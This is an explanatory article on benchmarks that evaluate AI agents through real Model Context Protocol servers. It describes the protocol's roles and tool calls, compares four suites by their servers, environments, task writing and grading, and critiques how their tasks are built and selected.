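# Benchmarks that test AI agents on real Model Context Protocol servers

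## What the benchmarks test and what came before them

Benchmarks on Model Context Protocol servers are sets of tasks that measure how well a language model can do practical work through outside software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to files, databases, search engines and other systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a language model through this standard. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) report in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* that one public index listed more than 13,000 of these servers by 2025. That same year, several research groups began testing models by connecting them to real MCP servers, giving them jobs such as planning a trip or reorganising a code repository, and checking whether they finished.

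Before MCP, whoever built an AI application had to write a separate connector for each outside service. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol compares the standard to a USB-C port: one shape of plug for many devices. OpenAI and Google committed to it, as Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, note, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the software kits for building with MCP at over 400 million a month. (Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same packages again and again.)

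### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

*Architecture* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, distinguishes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation and exchanges messages with the language model. For each server, the host creates one client, which communicates only with that server. The server does the work or passes it to an outside service, and it can run on the user's machine or remotely. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Data passed between servers therefore goes through the host, and usually through the model.

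A server can offer resources (data to read), prompts (reusable templates) and tools, as *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The benchmarks test how agents use tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the function accepts and their types. A client gets these definitions by sending the server a `tools/list` request, and the host passes them to the model as text. The model has no other information about the tools, apart from anything it learned in training.

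The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The program around it, called the harness, makes the call, returns the result and prompts the model for its next step. The model and harness together make up an agent. In a benchmark, the harness takes the place of the host, and no user is watching.

### One request through two servers

Suppose that a user writes: "Put Saturday's forecast for Leeds in my note about the walk with Amina." The host has connections to two servers, one for weather and one for notes (both invented here). The weather server's reply to `tools/list` includes this definition:

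```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for one place on one day",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string", "description": "City name or postcode" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["location", "date"]
  }
}
```

The schema requires two arguments, both of them strings of text. The model works out the date of the coming Saturday and outputs a call, which the client wraps in a `tools/call` message and sends to the weather server:

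```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": { "location": "Leeds", "date": "2026-10-10" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the forecast and returns a result:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Leeds, 10 October: rain from 14:00, high of 12 °C" }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then calls `find_notes` on the notes server with the query "Amina" and gets back an identifier, `n-417`. Next, it calls `append_to_note` with that identifier and a sentence about rain in the afternoon. When the confirmation arrives, the model writes a short reply to the user and requests no more tools, which ends the run. The run has three tool calls and four turns, where a turn is one cycle in which the model responds and the harness runs any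 calls in the response.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another page of the specification, gives a similar example of an identifier, this time for a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns its identifier, which the model must include in every later call because the server cannot rely on the connection to tell which basket the caller means. A long task can involve dozens of such details, and a mistake in copying any of them can send an edit to the wrong place.

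Some mistakes produce an error message. Had the model sent "Saturday" as the date, the weather server could have returned a result with `isError` set to true and text explaining the correct format. The specification classes this as a tool execution error and recommends that the client show it to the model, which can then try again. Calling a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which the maintainers expect models to be less likely to recover from. Other mistakes produce no error. A mistaken forecast for Leeds, Alabama, would satisfy the schema and the server would report success, but the note would be wrong. Detecting this mistake requires knowing what the note should contain, so a benchmark needs a grader as well as a set of tools.

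The example also hides a cost. A language model's programming interface generally keeps no memory between requests, so the host has to send everything again on every turn. Ding and colleagues write the length of the text that the model receives on turn *N* as

*L*(*N*) = *S*(*N*) + [*p*(1) + *o*(1) + … + *p*(*N*−1) + *o*(*N*−1)] + *p*(*N*)

where *S* is the system prompt with its descriptions of servers and tools, *p*(*i*) is the user's message or tool result that opens turn *i*, and *o*(*i*) is what the model wrote in reply. Each long result stays in the sum for all the turns that follow it. They measured the effect with Cline, an open-source coding assistant, connected to MCP servers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received on average about 27,000 tokens (fragments of words) per request and wrote about 270. With two small servers this hardly matters. With several hundred tool descriptions it becomes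 a design problem, and the makers of the benchmarks solved it in different ways.

The messages above follow the July 2026 revision of the protocol, but the benchmarks date from 2025. Little has changed for the model. In the June 2025 revision, a server already listed each tool with a name, description and input schema (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The larger change is that the 2026 revision removed the standing session between client and server and made every request self-contained. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, developers whose software depended on session identifiers will have to do some work to migrate it. Anyone who reruns a 2025 suite on current software may have to do this work too.

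### Tool-calling benchmarks before MCP

Researchers were testing models on tool calls well before MCP servers existed. They used APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program call another) that they had collected from the web or written for the tests. Three of these earlier benchmarks appear repeatedly in the MCP papers.

ToolBench was designed for breadth, with 3,451 tools and 126,486 tasks by the count in *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote the tasks, and a language model also grades the runs. The third version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is far smaller, with 24 tools in eight domains by the count in *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025). According to that paper, BFCL checks the abstract syntax tree of the calls, which means it parses the model's output into a function name and arguments and checks those.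 τ-bench has 28 tools in two domains and 165 tasks. It includes a simulated user in the conversation, checks the final state the agent leaves, and repeats tasks to see whether the agent succeeds every time.

Wang and colleagues' main criticism of ToolBench and BFCL is that their APIs serve isolated functions. For example, the output of a currency converter is no use as input to an API that returns song lyrics, so a task that uses both is really two short tasks. Task writers then have to settle for a few calls or build a chain that no user would want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that τ-bench does better because its tools work together, but its two domains cannot offer much variety. They also object that tasks in the existing benchmarks tend to name the tool or spell out the step, so a model never has to infer which tool an ordinary request calls for.

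Mo and colleagues object instead that API-Bank (another early benchmark, with 73 tools) and ToolBench rely on simulated or unstable APIs. They say more than half of ToolBench's APIs no longer work.

These descriptions come from papers on rival benchmarks and need some care. Wang and colleagues count 19 tools in MCPEval, one of the first benchmarks to use MCP, while Mo and colleagues count 77. The comparison table in *MCP-Bench* lists 28 domains for MCP-Bench itself, but 28 is its number of servers. Elsewhere the paper sorts those servers into eleven functional domains but lists twelve.

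The complaint about isolated functions also seems to be less about protocols than about the supply of tools. MCP doesn't require one tool's output to fit another tool's input, and several of MCP-Bench's own servers offer only one tool each. But someone who writes a server for GitHub or for scientific computing normally bundles tools that people use together, and every server answers the same `tools/list` request. Researchers could therefore use thousands of existing tools, most of them written for users rather than for tests, whereas τ-bench and BFCL had depended on their own toolsets. This larger supply seems to be the real advance, but it created a new difficulty because researchers no longer control how the tools behave.

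The first benchmarks to use MCP took only partial advantage of it. MCP-RADAR adapted older test sets, such as HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school arithmetic), into MCP tasks. Luo and colleagues object that such tasks reveal little about real applications and that models may have already seen the answers in training. MCPWorld relied heavily on graphical interfaces. MCPBench (a different benchmark from MCP-Bench) covered ten servers and gave the model all their tools directly, so the model did not have to search for them.

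### The four suites

LiveMCPBench was the first of the four larger suites. Mo and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built it to test whether an agent can find suitable tools among more than 500 when given an everyday request about office work, news, leisure, money, travel or shopping. They kept only servers that need no access key, so that other groups could install the whole collection.

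Salesforce AI Research then released MCP-Universe. It uses fewer servers, chosen for well-known services such as Google Maps, GitHub, Yahoo Finance and the 3D-design program Blender. Luo and colleagues rejected LiveMCPBench's use of a language model as judge and wrote code to check the answers instead.

Wang and colleagues, at Accenture and UC Berkeley, then built MCP-Bench, whose requests are deliberately vague and often involve several servers. In one task, a user wants a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver, with driving times, campsites, park alerts and a daily forecast. The useful tools are on three servers: Google Maps, a weather service and a national parks directory. The request does not name any tools.

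Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote *MCPMark*, the latest of the four benchmarks, partly as a criticism of the others. They argue that agents in the earlier suites mostly look things up or interact only briefly, whereas real work also means creating, changing and deleting things. Their tasks therefore start in a prepared environment, such as a Notion workspace, a GitHub repository or a PostgreSQL database, and the agent has to leave it in the correct state.

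| Suite | Makers | MCP servers and tools | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | Mo and colleagues | 70 servers, 527 tools | 95 | LLM judge |
| MCP-Universe | Luo and colleagues | 11 servers, 133 tools | 231 | Scripts |
| MCP-Bench | Wang and colleagues | 28 servers, 250 tools | 104 | Rules plus LLM judge |
| MCPMark | Wu and colleagues | 5 servers | 127, from 38 initial states | Scripts |

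The number of servers a benchmark uses is a poor guide to its difficulty. MCPMark has the fewest, but one of its tasks can require an agent to read a whole database and then change it correctly in several places.

### The working parts of a benchmark

Luo and colleagues give a formal description that fits all four suites fairly well. A task *τ* = (*G*, *C*, *T*) consists of a goal *G*, a starting context *C*, and the set *T* of tools the agent can use. An agent is a pair (*m*, *a*) of a language model *m* and an agent architecture *a*, which is roughly what the harness supplies. Running the agent on the task produces a trajectory, the full record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. An evaluation function *E*(*m*, *a*, *τ*) returns 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not. The average of *E* over all tasks is the success rate.

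Wang and colleagues describe the same situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an actor that changes the state of its surroundings but sees only part of that state. Unlike the simpler notation, this model makes explicit that the agent sees only what its tools return, not the notes or the database themselves. Their reward can be any value between 0 and 1, which allows partial credit.

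Defining these symbols for the request about Leeds takes several decisions. Whoever turns the request into a benchmark task has to decide where the tools run. The weather server could query a live service, meaning an outside service in ordinary use whose contents the benchmark does not control, but then the right answer would change from day to day. It could instead read from a stored copy. Someone also has to word the request so that it sounds like a user and still has an answer that a grader can check, and prepare the initial state, which here is a set of notes that includes one about Amina.

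The agent may get only the two servers the task needs, those two among many distractor servers (ones the task does not need), or a search function it must use to find the tools itself. The harness sets how the tool descriptions reach the model, how very long results are handled, and how many turns the agent may take.

A verification script can grade a run by checking the note for the right forecast, or a second language model, called an LLM judge, can use the trajectory to grade whether the agent did the job. Finally, the researchers turn the graded runs into a score. An agent may update the note correctly on one run and fail on the next with the same request, so the success rate depends on how many times the researchers run each task and whether they require one success in four attempts or all four.

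## Where the tools run: live services, packaged servers and resettable copies

All four suites use real MCP server programs, but they differ in what those programs connect to. An MCP server usually holds very little data itself. The GitHub server, for example, contains no repositories. The server turns a tool call into a request to something else, which might be a company's online service, a folder on the tester's laptop or a database that a researcher filled in advance.

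MCP-Universe and MCPMark both use the MCP server for Playwright, a Microsoft program for controlling a web browser. In MCP-Universe, the browser opens public websites, and in some tasks the agent must find the price of a flight on a future date. In MCPMark, it mostly opens an imitation shop and an imitation discussion forum that run on the tester's own machine. The agent clicks and types with much the same tools in both suites, but the flight price may change by the next day, while the shop's prices stay the same until an agent changes them.

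### Live services and the accounts they need

Luo and colleagues made real services a founding principle of MCP-Universe and configured each server with the actual addresses and login methods of the service behind it. Four of their six domains query outside services directly:

- Google Maps for navigation (45 tasks)
- GitHub for repository management (33 tasks)
- Yahoo Finance for financial analysis (40 tasks)
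- Google Search, with a server that fetches web pages, for web searching (55 tasks)

In one navigation task, the agent must find a café in Singapore that three friends can reach in roughly equal driving times. The right answer depends on which cafés Google Maps lists on the day of the run.

The other two domains use programs on the tester's machine. The 19 Blender tasks involve 3D modelling, including creating objects, setting up lights and choosing materials. The 39 Playwright tasks use a local browser, but it loads pages from the public web. In total, 212 of the 231 tasks rely on a live service or website, and only the Blender tasks seem not to need one. Four further servers (Notion, weather, dates and a calculator) support the main ones and make some tasks more complex.

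Luo and colleagues describe most of their servers as official, and their code links for GitHub, Notion and Playwright do lead to the companies' own repositories. The Google Maps and page-fetching servers come from collections kept by the Model Context Protocol project. But five of the eleven links (Yahoo Finance, Blender, Google Search, weather and dates) lead to Salesforce's own repository for the benchmark. The researchers can therefore keep these five programs unchanged, although Yahoo and Google still control what the finance and search servers return.

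Anyone who wants to rerun the suite needs accounts. Google Maps requires an access key, and GitHub and Notion require a token that belongs to a particular user. On GitHub the agent then acts as that user. In one task it must:

1. create a repository called `ai-code-reviewer` with three branches
2. add several files, one of them copied from another organisation's public repository
3. open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another

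Another task asks the agent to find Hugging Face repositories with "diffusers" in their names, count the open bug reports in each, and save the counts in a new repository. The agent therefore reads from repositories the benchmark does not control and writes to the tester's account. The new repository remains after the run, and unless someone deletes it, the next agent will find part of its work already done. A spare GitHub account seems a sensible precaution. The grading scripts also need access to live services, because some of them look up the current answer.

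Wang and colleagues also describe MCP-Bench's 28 servers as live and "production-grade". Media and research have four servers each, and finance, science and software development have three each. The rest cover subjects such as travel, health and mathematics, and one covers divination. The number of tools per server ranges from one, in Call for Papers, FruityVice (facts about fruit) and Movie Recommender, to 35 in BioMCP, a biomedical server. BioMCP, Scientific Computing (26 tools) and Medical Calculator (22) supply about a third of the suite's 250 tools.

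The servers called "live" here differ in whether their results can change from day to day. One task uses BioMCP and a server for searching research papers to investigate why melanoma patients with a certain mutation become resistant to treatment. The user wants the clinical trials that are recruiting now and the ten most recent reports of serious side effects in a US government database, so hospitals and regulators can change the right answer at any time. The Scientific Computing server loads data, performs matrix operations and draws charts, so it should give the same result for the same input on any day.

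MCP-Bench needs at least some API keys, since one of its servers is Google Maps. Cleaning up after a run seems much easier than in MCP-Universe, at least for the example tasks that Wang and colleagues print. For the melanoma task and the hiking trip from Denver, the tools they list search, look things up and download papers. None of them edits anyone's account, so a run leaves behind at most a few downloaded files.

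### A toolset without keys

Mo and colleagues treated the keys as the main obstacle. They found that most MCP servers need a proprietary key or a connection to a third-party service. To test agents on hundreds of tools, a research group would have to register with dozens of companies, and so would any group that wanted to repeat the test.

LiveMCPBench drew its key-free toolset from 5,588 server configurations in an online marketplace (a configuration tells a host how to start a server and what to supply to it). Every server that depends on a key was removed. The remaining tools were sorted into five categories (discovery, visualisation, file access, location and miscellaneous), and poor implementations were removed after manual inspection. This left 70 servers with 527 tools.

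Finally, they packaged the collection in Docker, which bundles programs with their libraries so they run the same way on different machines. Another group can start all 70 servers together without editing dozens of configuration files.

The toolset needs no keys, but it still needs the internet. Docker preserves a news server's code, but the news it returns still changes. Mo and colleagues write that they decoupled the toolset from external dependencies, which can only be true of keys and accounts, because many of their tasks depend on current information. Tasks on news, share prices, weather, tickets and products rely on servers that fetch live data. Servers that read spreadsheets, manage files or draw charts can work inside the container. Of the five categories, discovery and location tools probably go online most often, and file access and visualisation tools least.

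The filter also excludes some kinds of work, because a key often identifies the user's account as well as granting access to the service. Without one, an agent cannot read a person's email, edit a team's Notion page or change a private repository. The travel and shopping examples that Mo and colleagues give reflect this limit, since they involve searching for tickets and recommending products but not booking or buying anything.

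Agents in LiveMCPBench can still create and change things. Wu and colleagues, who built MCPMark, describe LiveMCPBench's tasks as a varied mix of creating, reading, updating and deleting, and MCP-Universe's as read-heavy. But LiveMCPBench's agents have no accounts to work in, so they presumably do most of their writing in local files.

LiveMCPBench offers far more tools than the other suites, but it leaves out many of the services that people use at work. It excludes servers that need keys or outside connections, so the GitHub and Google Maps servers central to MCP-Universe would not qualify. If most MCP servers have such requirements, the collection is an unrepresentative sample of what people install.

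### Prepared environments

MCPMark uses only five servers, but Wu and colleagues put their effort into the environments the agent works in. They prepared 38 initial states because, in their view, earlier suites start tasks in generic or nearly empty environments. The figures in this table are theirs, with the initial states counted by service.

| Service | Tools | Tasks | Initial states | Where the server program runs | What the agent works on |
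|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 14 | 30 | 10 | Tester's machine | Local folders |
| PostgreSQL | 9 | 21 | 7 | Tester's machine | A local database |
| Playwright | 21 | 25 | 5 | Tester's machine | Websites, mostly local |
| Notion | 19 | 28 | 10 | Tester's machine | Pages held by Notion |
| GitHub | 94 | 23 | 6 | GitHub | Repositories held by GitHub |

Most of the initial states come from existing material. For Notion, Wu and colleagues used templates from its public marketplace, such as a travel planner for Japan and a guide to Toronto. For GitHub, they used established projects with real histories, including Anthropic's `claude-code` and OpenAI's `harmony`, and added one repository of their own. The databases are public samples, including one for a DVD rental business and one about Lego. The folders contain the researchers' own files, files that language models wrote, a legal document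 on venture financing, and two open-source projects.

The websites come mainly from WebArena, an earlier benchmark for web-browsing agents. Twenty-one of the 25 Playwright tasks use its forum, its shop or the shop's administration pages. These all run locally, so an agent can change orders and prices without affecting real customers. Wu and colleagues wrote the remaining pages, including a login form with a Cloudflare check that the visitor is human. They host these pages online, so some tasks need internet access even when the browser runs on the tester's machine.

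MCPMark uses remote interfaces for Notion and GitHub because both are hosted services. Notion stores its pages on its own computers, and its official MCP server only forwards the agent's calls to them. For GitHub, MCPMark's harness connects to an MCP server that GitHub operates rather than running one locally. PostgreSQL and the file system don't need a remote service, since anyone can install PostgreSQL and every computer has a file system.

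The researchers could have avoided this by building imitations of both services. Wu and colleagues argue against imitations in general. They say that AppWorld, an earlier benchmark with simulated apps, and similar environments use custom wrappers or research interfaces, which do not behave like production systems. With official servers, an agent faces the same interfaces and conditions as in ordinary use.

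This argument is strongest for GitHub. In one task, the agent sets up a workflow that checks the code in every pull request with ESLint, a program that finds errors in JavaScript. GitHub's servers have to run that check, and an imitation would need to reproduce the system that triggers it and reports the result. Editing a Notion page looks easier to imitate, though someone would still have to build the copy and keep it accurate.

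The choice requires testers to have an account with both companies. It also splits the suite into 51 tasks on remote services and 76 on local ones, and agents' scores differ between the two groups.

### One task from initial state to reset

In every MCPMark run, the harness sets up the initial state, the agent works, a verification script checks the resulting state, and the harness restores the original state. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a task in Notion.

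The initial state is a page called "Online Resume", made from one of the marketplace templates. It has contact details, a work history, a section on interests and a list of projects. The list includes an old project named GUIMark, which ran from May to August 2023. The instructions ask the agent to:

1. delete the outdated project
2. add a new project called MCPMark
3. add a divider, a heading and a paragraph after the projects
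4. add a skills section with at least three skills, below the section on interests

The agent doesn't know the page's identifier or layout, so it first calls `post-search` with the query "Online Resume". Notion returns an identifier, which the agent passes to `get-block-children` to list the page's blocks (Notion's name for headings, paragraphs and other pieces of content). It then makes its changes with tools such as `update-a-database` and `patch-block-children`. These edits change the live Notion page, so anyone who opened it in a browser would see them. When the agent has finished, it writes a message saying that everything is set and describing its updates.

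The script ignores this message and checks the page. MCPMark has replaced GUIMark, with dates from June to September 2025, and there is a skills section below the interests. But the run fails because the script finds only one skill and cannot find the divider, heading and paragraph that should follow the projects.

After the check, the harness restores the page by putting GUIMark back on the list and removing the new project and the lone skill. Otherwise, the next agent would look for an outdated project that no longer existed, and it might get credit for a skills section that another agent had written.

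The same problem would arise between tasks, because four of them start from this résumé page. Wu and colleagues also run each task four times for nearly every model, which makes 508 runs per model, with something to restore each time.

Restoring the state is simplest on the tester's own machine, where the harness can delete the altered folder or database and start again from a saved copy. For Notion and GitHub, the harness has to use the companies' interfaces, presumably by creating a fresh copy of the page or repository and discarding the used one. Wu and colleagues describe all of these environments as sandboxed, but the sandboxing is weaker for Notion and GitHub. A dedicated test account keeps the agent away from other people's pages and repositories. However, the companies still control the software that answers the agent's calls, and a reset restores only the contents of the account.

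## How the tasks are written

Wang and colleagues had a language model write the requests given to the agent in MCP-Bench. People wrote the requests for MCP-Universe and LiveMCPBench, and ten experts worked with two AI agents to write those for MCPMark. The requests range in length from one line about saving the day's news as a PDF to instructions that average nearly 300 words.

### Building tasks from chains of tools

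Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the tool descriptions from one, two or three servers and asked it to find dependency chains, in which one tool's output becomes another tool's input. The request about Leeds contained a short chain, from `find_notes` to `append_to_note`. Similarly, in MCP-Bench's server for the Metropolitan Museum, `search-museum-objects` returns the ID numbers of matching objects, and `get-museum-object` takes one of those numbers and returns the object's details.

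That chain follows from the tools themselves, but the researchers also asked o4-mini to invent connections for the task, for instance by making one result decide which tool the agent should use next. o4-mini then wrote a single task around the chains, with instructions to give it "MAXIMUM complexity" and use tools from every server supplied. Each task had to include everything the agent needed that the tools couldn't provide, which ruled out web addresses, local files and phrases like "our database". Dates had to be relative ("next 7 days") so that the wording would work whenever someone ran the suite.

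A language model then scored each task from 1 to 10 for solvability and practical utility, and the tasks were filtered using thresholds of 9 for solvability and 5 for utility. The model based its scores on the task and the tool descriptions, without attempting the task. The utility threshold is also low, since a score of 4 or 5 on the researchers' scale means "Limited practical value, mostly academic exercise".

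Finally, o4-mini rewrote each task as something a person might say, a step the researchers call fuzzing. They banned tool names, platform names, lists, step-by-step instructions and stiff verbs such as "perform" and "execute", but kept the numbers that a calculation needs. Their instructions to o4-mini include the following short example pairs. The benchmark's own tasks are much longer.

| Before | After |
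|---|---|
| "Search for recent papers on CRISPR and summarize the key findings" | The user is giving a presentation on gene editing next week and asks about "the latest buzz around CRISPR" and any breakthroughs |
| "I need to analyze financial metrics for AAPL, GOOGL, and MSFT" | The user is thinking of rebalancing a portfolio, wonders how the same three companies have been doing, and asks which looks strongest |

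In the CRISPR pair, the agent now has to work out that it should look for papers. In the pair about shares, the goal also changes from a set of figures to a recommendation.

People also checked that the tasks were realistic and that an agent could carry them out. The finished suite has 56 tasks that use one server, 30 that use two and 18 that use three.

### How vague the requests are

Many of the finished requests are casual but specific. In one, a student wants to write about seating in ancient Egypt and mentions both the Met and Wikipedia, the two servers the task needs. In another, a clinician asks for a Cockcroft-Gault estimate of kidney function and a CHA2DS2-VASc score for stroke risk. The medical server's tools include `crcl_cockcroft_gault` and `chads2_vasc_score`. A real clinician would use those names, so the request is plausible, but the agent has little to infer. The wording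 is also sometimes unnatural. Six of the seven further examples in Wang and colleagues' appendix end with the same demand for "concrete data and verifiable sources".

Other requests leave out something the agent needs. In one request of more than 200 words, a camper driving from San Jose to Yosemite asks for three campgrounds that are open "on my dates" but never gives the dates. The nearest clue is a question about the weather over the next few days. The camper does specify showers, drinking water and a grocery shop within about five kilometres of the campsite.

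Gaps like this can affect the score because Wang and colleagues instruct the LLM judge to grade task completion against the detailed version, which the agent never sees. The same instructions allow that an agent may interpret the vague request differently and still be right, but it could still lose marks for missing a detail that the rewrite left out.

A person given the Yosemite request would probably ask when the trip was. MCP-Bench has no simulated user to answer, and its task-writing instructions require that the agent never need more information. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can interpret a loosely worded request, but not whether it asks questions when it should.

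### Writing tasks by hand

Luo and colleagues wrote MCP-Universe's tasks themselves because MCP was new and they had few good examples of its use. They chose four or five types of task for each of the six domains, 28 in all. The navigation tasks, for example, cover route planning, optimal stops, location searching and place finding, while the financial ones include dividend analysis and trading strategies. Other members of the team then checked each task for feasibility, ambiguity and correctness.

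They also discarded tasks that were too easy and came up with new ones to replace them. A task was too easy if language models could easily complete it without any MCP server, or if they could consistently solve it with the servers within five retries.

Dropping questions that models can answer from memory keeps the benchmark a test of tool use. Some browser tasks, for example, ask how many goals a footballer scored, which a model might remember from its training data. The other condition, dropping tasks that models solve with the tools, only makes the benchmark harder.

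For LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues recruited six computer science students, three to propose tasks and three to validate them. The proposers drew on their own experience and could also take ideas from a language model, provided the resulting task was checked for authenticity. Each proposer then completed their task with the benchmark's tools and wrote down its key points, which are the subtasks or conditions that a successful run must complete or meet. The validators reviewed the tasks and tool calls and removed duplicates and substandard tasks, reducing 300 proposals to 95.

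The six computer science students who proposed the tasks also completed them, which is stronger evidence that the available tools were sufficient at the time than a model's solvability score. But six computer science students are a narrow source of everyday requests, even if the subjects are fairly common. The tasks that Mo and colleagues quote are also short, such as converting a YouTube video to MP3.

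### Raising the difficulty in rounds

Wu and colleagues thought that neither people nor agents alone could easily write the tasks they wanted for MCPMark. They paired each human expert with a task creation agent, which proposes tasks, and a task execution agent, which helps to carry them out. The expert picks a prepared environment and a topic, and the work then proceeds as follows:

1. The expert and the creation agent explore the environment to learn what it contains.
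2. The agent proposes a task, or makes an existing one harder by removing unnecessary instructions, hiding the information better, lengthening the material or adding steps.
3. The agent drafts a verification script. The expert completes the task with the execution agent's help, and they correct the script until it matches the instructions.
4. They repeat the second and third steps to increase the difficulty while keeping the task realistic and checkable.

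The guidelines include typical feedback for experts to give the creation agent. If a task's subtasks are unrelated, for example, the expert can tell the agent to make them "integrated rather than unrelated". Experts sometimes skipped the creation agent and wrote the instructions themselves.

The ten experts included doctoral students in computer science, designers, engineers and investors in AI. Each task took three to five hours of expert time, or 381 to 635 hours for all 127. The experts then reviewed one another's tasks, and a month-long community check followed. Tasks that no model solved received extra checks, since they could have been faulty rather than just very hard.

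The instructions average 288.6 words. The printed example for Playwright, which uses the login form with the Cloudflare check, tells the agent in eight numbered steps to use the Playwright tools to open the page, enter the supplied username and password, pass the check, sign in, and report the message that appears. The example lacks the "natural, conversational tone" that Wu and colleagues had asked the creation agent for.

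### What kinds of task result

| Suite | Writers | Evidence that a task is possible | Source of difficulty | Servers per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | o4-mini | A model's score, then human inspection | Instruction to make tasks as complex as possible | One to three |
| MCP-Universe | The researchers | Check by other team members | Replacement of tasks that models solve | One or several |
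| LiveMCPBench | Three students | The proposer completes the task | Everyday jobs that need several tools | Not fixed in advance |
| MCPMark | Experts with agents | An expert completes the task with an agent's help | Repeated rounds of added difficulty | One |

MCPMark's tasks involve the most creating, changing and deleting, partly by design. For the browser tasks, MCPMark told the agent that created them to favour operations over "only content reading". The tasks printed in MCP-Bench mostly require the agent to look things up and calculate. Two of MCP-Universe's six domains, repository management and 3D design, mainly involve making or changing something. They account for 52 of the 231 tasks, so the "read-heavy" label from Wu and colleagues fits more than three-quarters of the suite.

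Tasks that change things also seem to take longer. Wu and colleagues report an average of 16.2 turns per task for MCPMark, against 6.8 for MCP-Universe and 3.2 for LiveMCPBench. But Mo and colleagues report that models average between 8 and 26 steps on LiveMCPBench. The two groups evidently count differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Using several servers does not necessarily make a task harder for the strongest models. On MCP-Bench's scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.749 on tasks with one server and 0.750 on tasks with several. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 0.438 to 0.415. MCPMark shows that an exact request on one server can also be demanding if it involves enough changes that depend on one another.

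Exact wording makes automatic checks easier. A script can check for a file with a specified name, but it can't easily determine which of three companies "looks strongest". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that MCPMark lacks tasks with ambiguous intent and suggest adding some, which would test whether an agent can infer what a user means or ask a clarifying question.

### Do people ask for such things?

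*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) argues that MCP-Bench's tasks differ from the open-ended problems people really have because MCP-Bench derives them from the available tools.

MCP-Bench has 56 single-server tasks covering all 28 of its servers, an average of two each. The two-server tasks come from 15 combinations of servers and the three-server tasks from nine, also with an average of two tasks per combination. If every server has two tasks of its own, as these averages suggest, the server for I Ching divination has as many as Google Maps, and the mix of tasks reflects the list of servers rather than how often people need them.

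The rule that a task must use every server also leads to odd requests. The medical task has three servers, one of which is the fruit server FruityVice. In it, a clinician treating a 60-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol asks for kidney function, cardiovascular risk, corrected sodium and a steroid conversion, and then for the nutrition facts for a medium apple and a medium banana.

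Another task shows the effect of asking for maximum complexity. A student has a 3 × 3 covariance matrix for three investments and wants to scale it slightly if its determinant is zero or very small. The agent must then find the condition number, which measures how sensitive calculations with the matrix are to small errors, and switch to a different method if the number exceeds 100. But scaling a matrix whose determinant is zero leaves the determinant at zero. The condition number of this matrix is only about 4.4, so the agent will never need the other method.

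Starting from the tools is still reasonable to some extent, because an agent without a suitable tool can't show whether it would have used one well. People also choose tools to fit their needs, so someone who connects a national parks server to an assistant probably wants to know about parks. The objection is weak for the camping trips, which combine maps, weather and parks, but much stronger when a request has to combine unrelated servers. The utility score and the human inspection were meant to catch contrived tasks, but the task about the apple and banana passed both.

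Jia and colleagues started with tasks instead of tools. They took 361 tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, and had OpenAI's o3 write code to solve them. They turned 72 working solutions into MCP tools and added 192 tools from existing servers. Reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that suited only a single task, leaving 158. At least one tool makes the work more efficient in 250 of the 361 tasks. No tool does so for the other 111, so an agent also has to recognise when not to use the tools. MCP-Bench's procedure can't produce tasks where no tool helps, because it starts every task from a chain of tools.

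This approach has its own bias, since some of the tools were first written as solutions to the test tasks. A user's servers are unlikely to match their work so closely.

The available tools also influenced the tasks in the other MCP suites. Mo and colleagues chose everyday tasks partly because most MCP servers provide current information, such as news. Luo and colleagues organised their tasks around chosen services, and MCPMark's creation agent receives a description of the tools before it proposes a task. In these suites, though, a person could reject a combination of tools that made no sense before it became a task.

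### Selecting tasks that models fail

Removing tasks that current models solve necessarily raises the failure rate. Suppose 100 requests represent what people ordinarily ask for, and a model always completes 70 of them and completes each of the other 30 in 20% of attempts. Its success rate is 76%. If researchers replace the 70 with tasks like the other 30, the success rate falls to 20%, even though neither the model nor what users want has changed.

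MCP-Universe's rule is less drastic because it removes a task only if a model solves it "consistently". This may mean that the model must succeed in all five attempts. A task that the model completes with probability *p* on each attempt would then stay in the suite with probability 1 − *p*⁵. This is 97% for a task the model completes half the time, 41% for one it completes nine times in ten, and 5% for one it completes 99 times in a hundred. The finished suite would still contain some fairly easy tasks, but far fewer than the researchers first wrote.

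Selection can also distort the ranking of models. If researchers use one model to screen the tasks, they remove tasks that model does well but may keep tasks that other models do well, which puts the screening model at a disadvantage.

Selecting hard tasks still makes sense, because a task that every strong model completes can't distinguish between those models, and a suite full of such tasks can't measure further progress. Wu and colleagues describe MCPMark as a stress test. They accept that its difficulty makes it less useful for developing smaller models, and one of the models they tested did not pass a single task in any run. They propose a finer gradient of difficulty for future versions.

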